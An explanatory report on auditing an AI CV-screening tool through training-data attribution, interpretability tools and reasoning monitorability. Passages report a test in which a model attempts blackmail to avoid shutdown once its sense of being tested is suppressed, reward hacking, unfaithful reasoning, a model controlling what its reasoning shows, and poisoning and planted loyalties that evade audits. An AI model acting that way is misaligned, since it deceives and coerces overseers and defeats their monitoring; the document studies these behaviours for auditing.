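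Even if the bank identifies the component, how it can repair it may depend on the developer's earlier choices. Hopkins and colleagues analysed a simplified form of fine-tuning, in which a deployer can only reweight features that the developer's model has already learned. Suppose the developer trained its model so that its output hardly depended on sex, and the bank wants a score that hardly depends on age. Fine-tuning may unintentionally make the output depend more on sex, and the developer's choice can make it harder for the bank to reduce the dependence on age without losing accuracy. The bank could measure both effects by testing the fine-tuned model on its own CVs, but it might need a different base model to avoid them.

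## Experiments on tracing behaviour to training data

Suppose the model behind the bank's screening tool was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, a plausible amount for a large model. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is a little over 11 trillion words. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 86 years to read it all.

If the bank had the data, it could answer some questions without reading most of it. For example, it could estimate how much of the text is Italian by checking 10,000 documents at random. If 200 of them were Italian, the true share would very probably lie between 1.7% and 2.3%. But a random sample is little use for finding anything rare. If 500 documents out of 10 billion describe a certain training scheme, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including one. A computer can search the whole collection for the scheme's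 name, but only if somebody thinks to look for it.

Samples and searches show what the data contain. The bank may also want to know how the data affected the model, for example whether forum posts about a certain college caused its graduates to get a 5 instead of a 6. Training-data attribution methods try to answer such questions.

### Estimating what one document did

The most direct test, removing the posts and training the model again, costs far too much to use for one document, let alone for each of billions. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write it in this form:

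influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document and z′ is the output to explain, such as a CV followed by a score of 5. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. The Hessian, H, describes how quickly the gradient of the average loss over all the training data changes as the weights change. Multiplying the document's gradient by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives an estimate of how far each weight would shift without the document. The raised T means that the last step multiplies these shifts by the gradient for z′, weight by weight, and adds up the results.

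Suppose the model had only one weight, with a loss gradient of −3 for the document and −2 for the score, and a curvature of 6. The influence is then (−2) × (1/6) × (−3) = 1. It is positive because raising the weight would reduce the loss on both the document and the score, so without the document the model would have been less likely to give that score. If the rest of the data constrained the weight more tightly, with a curvature of 12, the influence would be only 0.5. Dividing the influence by the number of training documents gives the estimated change in loss on the score from removing this document.

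The formula requires the model's weights, to calculate the gradients, and the training data. Even a bank that runs an open-weight model usually can't use it, because the bank has the weights but not the training data.

Even the developer can't use the formula as it stands, because H is too large. For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion rows and a billion columns, or 10¹⁸ entries. Researchers therefore approximate H. The crudest method ignores curvature and only checks whether the two gradients point the same way. Other methods estimate the curvature from compressed gradients or one layer at a time, and they need at least one pass through the training data.

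Sindlinger and colleagues also point out that the formula assumes training ended at the bottom of a smooth valley in the loss, where any small change to the weights would increase it. Developers rarely train a language model that far, and the loss around the final weights is often flat or curves downward in some directions. Researchers can adjust the formula for this, but it then no longer estimates quite the same thing as removing a document and retraining.

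### How well the estimates match retraining

Researchers test an attribution method by removing random groups of training examples, retraining the model and comparing the actual changes in loss with those the method predicted. The usual measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the method puts the changes in exactly the right order and about 0 if it does no better than chance.

By this measure, the usual approximations often do badly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of changing the data. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) instead calculated the influence exactly by working backwards through every step of a training run. They fine-tuned a model with two billion weights and removed random sets of 1% of the fine-tuning examples. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with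 the actual effects, while two leading approximations did no better than chance.

The exact calculation costs three to five times as much as the training run for each output explained. If a training run costs $100 million, explaining one applicant's score would cost $300 million to $500 million. This is still far cheaper than retraining the model without each example in turn, because one calculation estimates the influence of every training example.

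*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that one such calculation can cover any weighted combination of outputs. The paper uses this to estimate influences on many outputs from a smaller number of calculations, and tests the method on a language model with 92 million weights. A developer could use the same property to study the average gap between one college's graduates and everyone else in a single calculation, as many as one applicant would require. This would be more useful to a bank looking for bias than to an applicant who wants to know about her own case.

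The exact method may have problems besides the amount of computation it needs. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to small models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over a full training run of about 30,000 steps, numbers in the calculation grew too large for the computer to represent, and almost 45% of the influence scores were unusable. Capping the growth made every score a valid number, but the scores' correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2. Over stretches of 100 steps on a slightly larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

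Ilyas and Engstrom had warned that their method works only when small changes to the training data have small, orderly effects, which isn't true of many ordinary training processes. Their success with the two-billion-weight model was also on fine-tuning, which starts from a model that already works. So attribution looks more promising for the later, shorter stages of training than for pre-training. A developer might be able to trace a new bias to examples in last month's update but not to data from the months of pre-training before it. But Lee and colleagues used models thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, and larger models may behave differently.

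The text that mattered most also changed between training runs on the same data. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed or another training setting and scored the same pieces of text again, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a correlation of at most 0.09).

Kinds of text had more consistent effects across runs. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts repeatedly had unusually strong effects, whether helpful or harmful. The model solved none of 200 test problems when the researchers continued training without any worked examples, but solved 148 when they instead removed the same amount of text at random. Format may explain part of the difference, because the worked examples were laid out like the test.

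For the bank, knowing which kind of text caused a behaviour may be more useful than having a list of documents. If the developer found that forum posts in general lowered the scores of a college's graduates, it could filter out forum posts or give them less weight without knowing which posts caused the effect.

### Finding the documents behind a fact

Another way to test attribution is to check whether it picks out documents that are known to matter. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that could have taught them certain facts. For the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, for example, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland. For each fact that only the model with the full data had learned, they used three approximations of the influence function to rank about 5 million sentences,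 because scoring all the text would have taken too much compute.

At best, 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. For models trained on Wikipedia, the best figure was 26%. With one method on the Wikipedia model, about two-thirds of the top ten mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. The methods did better on some points of grammar, reaching 86% for the pattern in "there are few cars".

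These sentences aren't necessarily mistakes. Of the 3,221 facts that its data supported well, the Wikipedia model got roughly 660 right. The model trained without the relevant sentences failed on only 261 of those 660. It apparently got the other 400 or so right without training on any single sentence that stated them, though the researchers may have missed some wordings. A model could do this by combining related facts or by guessing from how often each name appears. In such cases there may be no particular document for attribution to find.

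Tracing is also difficult in the opposite case, when many documents state the same thing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each fact. When each fact appeared in a single document, the TRAK method found the right document about 90% of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. Another method's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the question reduced TRAK's success rate to nearly zero.

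Part of the problem is the loss, whose usual gradient for a word contains a factor of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that word. A word that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore counts for only a hundredth as much as it would without this factor, even if it is the word that states the fact. Most methods also average over the whole document, which dilutes the contribution of the few useful words with many irrelevant ones. When Yu and colleagues removed the factor and kept only the highest-scoring words in each document, the share of correct documents rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods and settings.

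This is encouraging for the bank, because a prejudice about a college would presumably appear in many documents in many different words. But a prejudice is vaguer than an invented fact with one correct answer, and the model learned the invented facts in fine-tuning rather than pre-training. A more relevant test would add a known bias to the pre-training text of a mid-sized model and check whether the improved methods could find it.

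### Matching words instead

Throughout the experiments by Yu and colleagues, a standard search formula that only compares words did well, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive names. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, also looks for matching words, but in the training data of a real model. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it to compare a model's output with trillions of training tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how it works:

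1. The tool splits the model's answer into tokens.
2. Starting at each word, it looks for the longest passage that also appears, word for word, in the training data. It does this with an index that sorts every position in the data by the text that follows, so that a computer can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.
3. It adjusts the ends of each passage so that no word is cut in half.
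4. It discards any passage that lies inside a longer one.

For an answer about the singer Celine Dion, the matches included her date of birth and a phrase about her winning the 1988 Eurovision Song Contest. A reader could follow these to the training documents and check the facts there.

A match shows that the model could have learned the phrase from a document, but not that it did. The same phrase may appear in thousands of places, and the model might have written it without any of them. OLMoTrace can also miss a document that mattered because its wording was different. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed the variables in pieces of code and tried to find the originals. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it was much worse than another method at ranking the true source near the top, because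 each new name interrupted the match.

The main output of the bank's model is a score, and a score such as "6" matches a vast number of training documents. Text matching would be more useful if the model wrote out its reasoning. If it wrote that graduates of a certain college "lack practical experience", and the same words appeared in a forum post in the training data, the bank could search for similar posts and test whether CVs from that college scored lower. Influence functions are meant to show whether the posts caused the low scores, but they can't yet do so reliably for pre-training data.

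### Traits that nobody can see in the data

Searching and sampling can also find a harmful influence only if it is visible in the text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that it always is, because it showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) largely followed the same design.

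Researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw away every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on these numbers without telling it about the animal. Then they asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each. When the animal was a wolf, one set-up raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. There was no effect for dolphins.

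Cloud and colleagues found that the student did not pick up the teacher's animal preference when the two had started from different models. They also gave a mathematical argument for why a shared starting point matters. If two models begin with the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs tends to move its weights in the same direction as the other's. The same weights affect how a model responds about both numbers and animals, so a student trained on the teacher's numbers can also pick up its preference.

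Later work suggests that a shared start strengthens the effect but is not essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared students trained on numbers from a biased teacher with students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of the first group favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in the second group did. Among that 97%, the median increase was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, the share fell to 19% and the median increase to 0.8 points. A few of these pairs still showed large effects, up to 61 points.

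Tang and colleagues also looked for what carried the preference. They made new lists that copied only how often the teacher had used each number, with each number chosen independently of the others. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models and 5% to 36% in larger models from the OLMo family. A person who read every list might therefore find nothing wrong, because much of the signal can lie in slightly unusual frequencies across all the lists. To detect them, someone would need to know how often the teacher used each number without the preference.

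Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. In most cases, it also weakened or disappeared when the student's system prompt differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when they adjusted all the weights of a small Pythia model, so it isn't purely a product of LoRA, but it may well be fragile. The experiments described here are also about favourite animals, and a bias in hiring might not spread in the same way. Still, a developer that trains on another model's output can't rule out an inherited bias just because the text looks clean.

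Deliberate tampering can also be hard to detect. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack of this general kind that survived all 11 data-level defences tested. Yet inspecting the data can succeed where other checks fail. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), questioning models from outside largely failed to reveal a planted loyalty, but sampling the training data exposed it. The bank would need the developer or an auditor to sample the data for it.

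### When the data are public

Anyone can inspect the training data of fully open models, such as those in the OLMo and Pythia families. A bank that used one of these models could count the Italian documents in the data, read the passages about particular colleges, and check whether the questions in a published test were included.

The bank would also benefit from outside research. Tang and colleagues could separate the effects of starting weights from those of training data because the makers of Pythia and OLMo had released sets of models that differed in one respect at a time. Outside researchers can study such questions without a developer's permission, and a bank can read their findings without employing anyone able to do the research.

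The bank would need equipment and specialists to do the work itself. At about four characters per token, 15 trillion tokens take up roughly 60 terabytes, not counting a search index. A large bank could manage that, but a small recruitment firm would probably need a search tool that someone else runs.

Attribution takes more computing power. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 730 hours on a single high-end processor, which a university could manage. But their largest training set was more than 2,500 times smaller than one of 15 trillion tokens, and they scored only a sample of it. Lee and colleagues left out two other attribution methods for lack of computing power, even though their largest model had just 152 million weights. Publishing the data therefore gives everyone the right to investigate, but for now only developers and a few well-funded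 laboratories would be able to carry out the more demanding investigations of large models.

Public training data also help mainly to explain the model trained on them. If the bank preferred a closed model, it couldn't use OLMo's data to find out which documents had shaped that model's scores. Findings about kinds of text are more likely to apply to other models, and the bank could ask the closed model's developer whether they apply to its model.

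### What disclosure would solve

If every developer opened its training data to deployers, or to auditors acting for them, the bank could get answers to many of its questions, including which languages and sources the model had learned from, how recent the text was, and what the developer had filtered out. The public summaries that EU law requires are too general to answer most of these questions.

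The bank could also learn whether the model was trained on another model's output, and which model produced it. Given the experiments on subliminal learning, this may be one of the most useful things a developer could disclose. The bank could then test that other model for the same bias.

Disclosing the training data wouldn't tell the bank why a particular applicant got a 6, and even the developer, which already has all the data, can't reliably work that out. Better methods and cheaper computing may help with some cases, but others may have no short answer. Suppose 10,000 documents each push the score down slightly, and removing any 100 of them makes no visible difference. A list of the ten most influential documents would be accurate but almost useless, because removing those ten wouldn't visibly change the score.

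The bank would do better to ask about changes between versions of the model. If graduates of a certain college scored lower after an update, the developer could compare the two versions and look for the cause in the training examples it had added between them. An update involves much less training than the whole run, and the developer has both the added examples and the earlier version. It could remove the suspect examples, repeat the update and send the bank the new scores. The bank could then check on its own CVs whether the gap had closed.

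## Experiments on tracing a model's reasoning

Comparing two versions of a model may show the bank that an update lowered one college's scores, but it won't explain why a particular applicant got a 5. That requires examining what the model computed while it processed her CV. Researchers have built several tools that do this by reading the model's activations.

These tools mostly produce claims about what a model represents, such as the applicant's sex. Such a claim can be true even if the information has no effect on her score. Researchers therefore test for an effect with an intervention, changing some of the activations while the model is running and checking whether the output changes.

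### Probes

A probe measures one concept, which the researcher chooses in advance. To build a probe for sex, a researcher could run the model on several hundred CVs from women and several hundred from men, and record the activations at one layer, or stage, of the computation. The simplest method is then to subtract the men's average activation from the women's, which gives a direction, *v*. For a new CV with activation *h*, the probe's reading is *v* · *h*, found by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results.

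Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose the applicant's activation is (5, 2, 1) and the direction for sex is (0, 0, 1). The activation's component along that direction is (5 × 0) + (2 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1. To test whether this component affects her score, the researcher removes it, which leaves (5, 2, 0), and lets the model finish. If her score rises from 5 to 7, something along that direction was lowering it. The researcher should also try subtracting a random vector of the same size, to check whether any disturbance would have changed the score.

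The hiring study neutralised directions for race and gender in much this way. Probes take little compute, and they suit a bank that already knows which bias worries it. But if the model gives lower scores to people who took time off to care for a parent, the bank won't find out unless someone has thought to build a probe for that.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. It is a separate network that learns, from activations on a large amount of text, a long list of directions called features. It then rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

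h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f is how active that feature is. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt activation, with a penalty that keeps most of the f's at zero. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active. For one CV, the few active features might be "nursing, 5; part-time work, 2". To test whether a feature matters, researchers raise or lower its f and see how the model's output changes.

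The rebuilt activation never exactly matches the original. If the autoencoder turns the applicant's (5, 2, 1) into (5, 2, 0), it has captured 29/30 of the activation by squared length, or about 97%. But the missing thirtieth tracked her sex, so the list of features would look nearly complete while omitting what the bank most wanted to know.

The loss in performance can be large. OpenAI reported in June 2024 that when it ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt by an autoencoder with 16 million features, performance fell to roughly that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

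In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of sparse autoencoders against simpler methods for recognising harmful requests from a model's activations, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. Ordinary probes did almost perfectly. Probes limited to a few of the autoencoder's features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests, and so did probes that read the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Later that year it announced that it would now judge its methods mainly by whether they helped with practical tasks, and would put less effort into complete descriptions of how models work.

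This comparison gives a bank worried that its model uses sex or ethnicity a good reason to start with a probe. It is weaker evidence about faults that nobody suspects yet, because the researchers knew what they were looking for. An autoencoder might still find an unsuspected feature, such as one for career breaks, that someone could then test with a probe.

### From Dallas to Austin

Probes and autoencoders give a list of what is present at one point in the computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace the steps between a prompt and an answer. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, using diagrams called attribution graphs. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, sets out the method:

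1. Researchers train a "replacement model", which uses features in place of the original's neurons, the small units that do much of the calculation. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so features are easier to label. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They run a prompt through the original and the replacement. Where the activations differ, they add the difference back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another, without trying to explain them.
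3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, then drop the contributions that made little difference.
4. They label the remaining features and group those with similar meanings by hand.

One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group that made the model more likely to name a capital. Together, this group and the Texas features activated features that promoted the answer "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model apparently combined two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

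Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the group for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

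Lindsey and colleagues then built a second graph from a prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, to find the model's features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used a representation of the state to choose the capital. Some of the other checks were less informative, because the procedure fixes activations in earlier layers, where certain effects are bound to match the graph. The researchers gave the most weight to changes in the model's answers.

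"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published examples are successes. When the method worked, a trained person could sometimes spot the main mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture within one to two hours. Checking it with interventions could take longer. These figures are from March 2025, and newer tools may be faster. But a CV has hundreds of words, compared with nine in the Dallas prompt, and usually no single intermediate fact comparable to "Texas".

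Suppressing a feature can change a model's answer even if that feature was not the main reason for it. Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model trained to exploit known biases in the system that rewarded it, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph showed that the features for those biases contributed only weakly. Other paths, some through features for herbs and other unrelated ingredients, contributed more. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

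The same could happen with a CV. If an applicant's score is close to the cut-off, neutralising a small influence could move her onto the shortlist, even though other influences did more to lower her score. The intervention would show that the small influence changed the outcome, which may be enough for a discrimination complaint, but it wouldn't show how much each influence contributed.

### Putting activations into words

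Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that someone still has to interpret the output of tools such as sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. A recruiter can't do much with a graph of features, but newer tools use a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A researcher gives it an activation from the CV-screening model and asks, for example, "Does the applicant have a gap in her employment?" The trainers teach the oracle using activations for which they already know the right answers. It may be less reliable on questions unlike those in its training, and a fluent answer doesn't show that the information was in the activation. The researcher can check an answer about employment gaps against the CV, but checking an answer about what lowered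 the score requires an intervention, usually with another tool.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder as two language models trained together. The first turns an activation into text, and the second is trained to rebuild the activation from that text alone. This builds a check into the training, because the rebuilt activation should be less accurate if the text leaves out something important.

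A researcher could test a description by editing it. If it includes "the applicant seems likely to leave soon", the researcher could delete those words, rebuild the activation from both the full and the shortened description, and add the difference to the activation in the original model. A rise in the score would support the description.

However, a good reconstruction shows only that the text carries information about the activation. Some of the text's statements could still be false. The two models might also come to use certain words in ways no human reader would recognise, much as lists of numbers carried a preference for wolves in the experiments on subliminal learning. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, consider free-text methods the most expressive way to read an activation, but warn that these methods are costly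 and can produce claims with no basis in the activation.

### A working memory inside the model

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published their paper in July 2026. Its title refers to the neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, in a "global workspace". The researchers looked for something that does a similar job in language models and took no position on whether models have experiences. They found intermediate steps that the model used but didn't write down, which is the interesting part for the bank.

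Their tool, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of words. It estimates which words the activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later on. In simplified form, there are two calculations for each layer:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here h is an activation in the middle of the model, and h_final is the last-layer activation for the same word or a later one. The derivative measures how much a tiny change in h would change h_final. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts to capture what an activation generally does instead of its use in one sentence. W is the table the model normally uses to convert its last activation into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and "norm" rescales the activation before that conversion.

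The researchers can also use the lens to intervene on a model's activations. To swap two concepts, they measure how much of each concept's direction an activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

The researchers mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, a swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

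To test whether the J-lens was picking out something special, the researchers used a different method to build probes for the hidden steps. They then split each probe's direction into a part made up of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically captured only 10–15% of the direction, measured by variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. That 28% fell to 6% when they prevented the remainder from acting through the J-lens part.

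### When the words are misleading

Two further experiments show why the bank shouldn't treat the list of words as a list of reasons. In the first, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the lens during all of these tasks but affected only some of them. Likewise, "woman" might appear in the lens while the model reads a CV without affecting the score.

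The second experiment shows the opposite problem. The model had to continue a text whose lines were all about the same length, so it had to keep track of how many characters each line contained. It broke its lines in about the right places, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked about the count. A model could therefore use an applicant's sex to score her CV without any related word appearing in the lens.

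It's unclear how much of CV scoring the lens would pick up. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every word, across a range of layers. The model then did badly at multi-step reasoning, summarising and translating, but almost as well as before at judging whether a text was positive or negative and at answering multiple-choice questions. Scoring a CV could resemble either kind of task. Matching a candidate's experience to an unusual job may take several steps, while a prejudice about a college might be closer to an automatic reaction.

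The researchers also used the lens to study how models behave in tests. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The lens listed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", along with "fake" and "fictional". The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed directions for words that suggested the scenario was artificial, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

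If the bank monitors its tool with fictional CVs, the model may recognise them as fictional and score them more carefully than real ones. The bank could reduce this risk by using real CVs with small changes instead.

Gurnee and colleagues describe several other limits. The basic lens lists only single words or parts of words, so a concept such as "career break" would at best appear in pieces. It also doesn't show how the words relate. "Gap", "parent" and "risk" could mean that the model counted a parental gap as a risk, or that it noticed all three separately. Some lists make no sense to anyone. The lens also finds little in the first third of the model's layers, and the researchers don't know whether this is due to the model or a flaw in the lens.

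Anthropic also published invited reviews of the work, in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One reviewer, Neel Nanda, leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team. He replicated the core findings on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, so they are less likely to be peculiar to Claude. On some of his prompts, though, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the hidden step, so those prompts were weaker evidence that the model had gone through that step.

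Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and to raise false alarms. He wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation, though he thinks the same is true of almost every existing interpretability method. He would use it mainly to suggest possibilities an investigator might not have considered. He points out that it finds the variables a model stores but doesn't show how the model computes them. In the applicant's case, the lens might show that the model had registered a gap in her employment, but not how it got from the gap to a 5.

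### What access the tools need

The requirements for building the tools vary widely, but those for applying them to one applicant's CV vary much less.

| Method | To build it | To apply it to one CV |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations for a set of labelled examples | The CV's activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations for a very large amount of text, and the computing power to train on them | The CV's activations |
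| Attribution graph | Weights, activations from every layer, and a trained replacement model | Weights, activations and attention patterns |
| Activation oracle | A second language model, and activations paired with questions and correct answers | The CV's activations |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two further language models, and many activations | The CV's activations |
| J-lens | Weights, and a set of ordinary prompts | The CV's activations, and the weights that turn activations into words |
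| Written reasoning | Nothing | The text of the reasoning, if the developer returns it |

A researcher testing a causal claim with any of the first six must also be able to change activations while the model runs. An ordinary API account doesn't let the user read or change them. A developer could build a probe and return its reading with each score, but the bank would have to trust that the probe measured what the developer claimed.

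A bank that runs an open-weight model is much better off, and it may not have to build every tool itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and ready-made natural language autoencoders for popular open models. Nanda found that the J-lens seemed to work well with ten prompts of 128 tokens, which is little enough data for outsiders to build one.

### Reading what the model writes

A bank with an API account can use only the tool in the last row of the table. If a model's written reasoning reliably gave the reasons for a score, the bank would not need the other tools.

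Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer. They often test this by adding a hint to a question, finding the cases where the hint changes the answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

Using attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues found that in one case Claude 3.5 Haiku had started from an answer suggested in the prompt and worked backwards, inventing an intermediate result that would lead to it. Similarly, if a bank's prompt included a recruiter's first impression of a job applicant, the model could take its score from the recruiter and produce a neat argument to support it.

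OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests of monitorability, which is how well one model can work out what another did from the text it produced. In some tests, the monitoring model had to judge whether a hint or another change had influenced an answer. In others, it had to identify the steps taken or predict a property of the result, such as whether the other model had cheated on a programming task.

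The measure multiplies two rates. If the second model catches 80% of the cases in which a hint had an influence and correctly clears 90% of the others, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears none.

GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing or almost nothing. The difference mostly disappeared when both models wrote at length. At medium effort, however, Astra's reasoning was much shorter than Sol's, and Astra scored lower on nearly every test. A bank that wanted to check the reasoning might therefore have to pay for more of it.

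Longer reasoning didn't always help. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers overall, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent rationale. Similarly, if a comment from a previous employer lowered an applicant's score at the bank, the reasoning might cover only her qualifications. But on the same health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the change more often than Sol's did. The bank should therefore keep both the reasoning and the final answer and compare them.

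OpenAI also tested how well its models could control the form and content of their reasoning. The full set has over 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem with an instruction such as avoiding certain words. OpenAI reported results for the question-answering tasks. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. In one example, the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered correctly.

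These results don't show that Astra hides its reasons when nobody asks it to. But the bank might tell the model to discuss only the job criteria. An older model might have ignored the instruction and revealed that it was considering something else. A model with better control could leave that out of its explanation and still give the same score.

Written reasoning is still useful. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read it did substantially better than those given only a model's actions and answers. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a difficult task inside unrelated text. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the most active J-lens directions damaged a model's arithmetic less when it wrote out the steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep them all in its activations.

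A model that has to write out its steps gives a reader more to check. But a capable model can probably score a CV without writing out any steps, so the steps it does write may have little to do with the score. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the results underline the need for auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

### One rejected applicant

Suppose the applicant who got a 5 took two years off to look after a child and suspects that the model lowered her score because of it. Suppose also that the bank runs an open-weight model, has kept the exact version that scored her, and employs someone who can use these tools.

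The analyst could start with the model's written reasoning, then use the J-lens or a natural language autoencoder to look for possible influences it left out. If words such as "gap" and "mother" appeared in the output near the applicant's employment dates, the analyst could use other CVs to build a probe for each concept. The probes would show whether the model had represented the gap and her sex.

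Next, the analyst could remove each direction in turn and score her CV again, perhaps averaging 20 runs per condition because scores vary. Suppose her average was 5.1 with nothing removed, 5.2 without the direction for sex, 6.8 without the direction for career gaps, and 5.1 without a random direction. The bank could then tell her that the model had probably marked her down for the gap. It should also delete the gap from her CV and check that the score rises similarly, because the direction might also represent things that often accompany career gaps, such as part-time work.

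That would be much better than what most rejected applicants get today, and the bank could use it to score her again without the influence of the gap or to look for other applicants with the same problem. But if removing the gap from her CV gives the same result, the bank may not have needed to look inside the model. Looking inside is most useful when a trait is hard to remove from the text, as when a model infers ethnicity from an applicant's college, club and way of writing.

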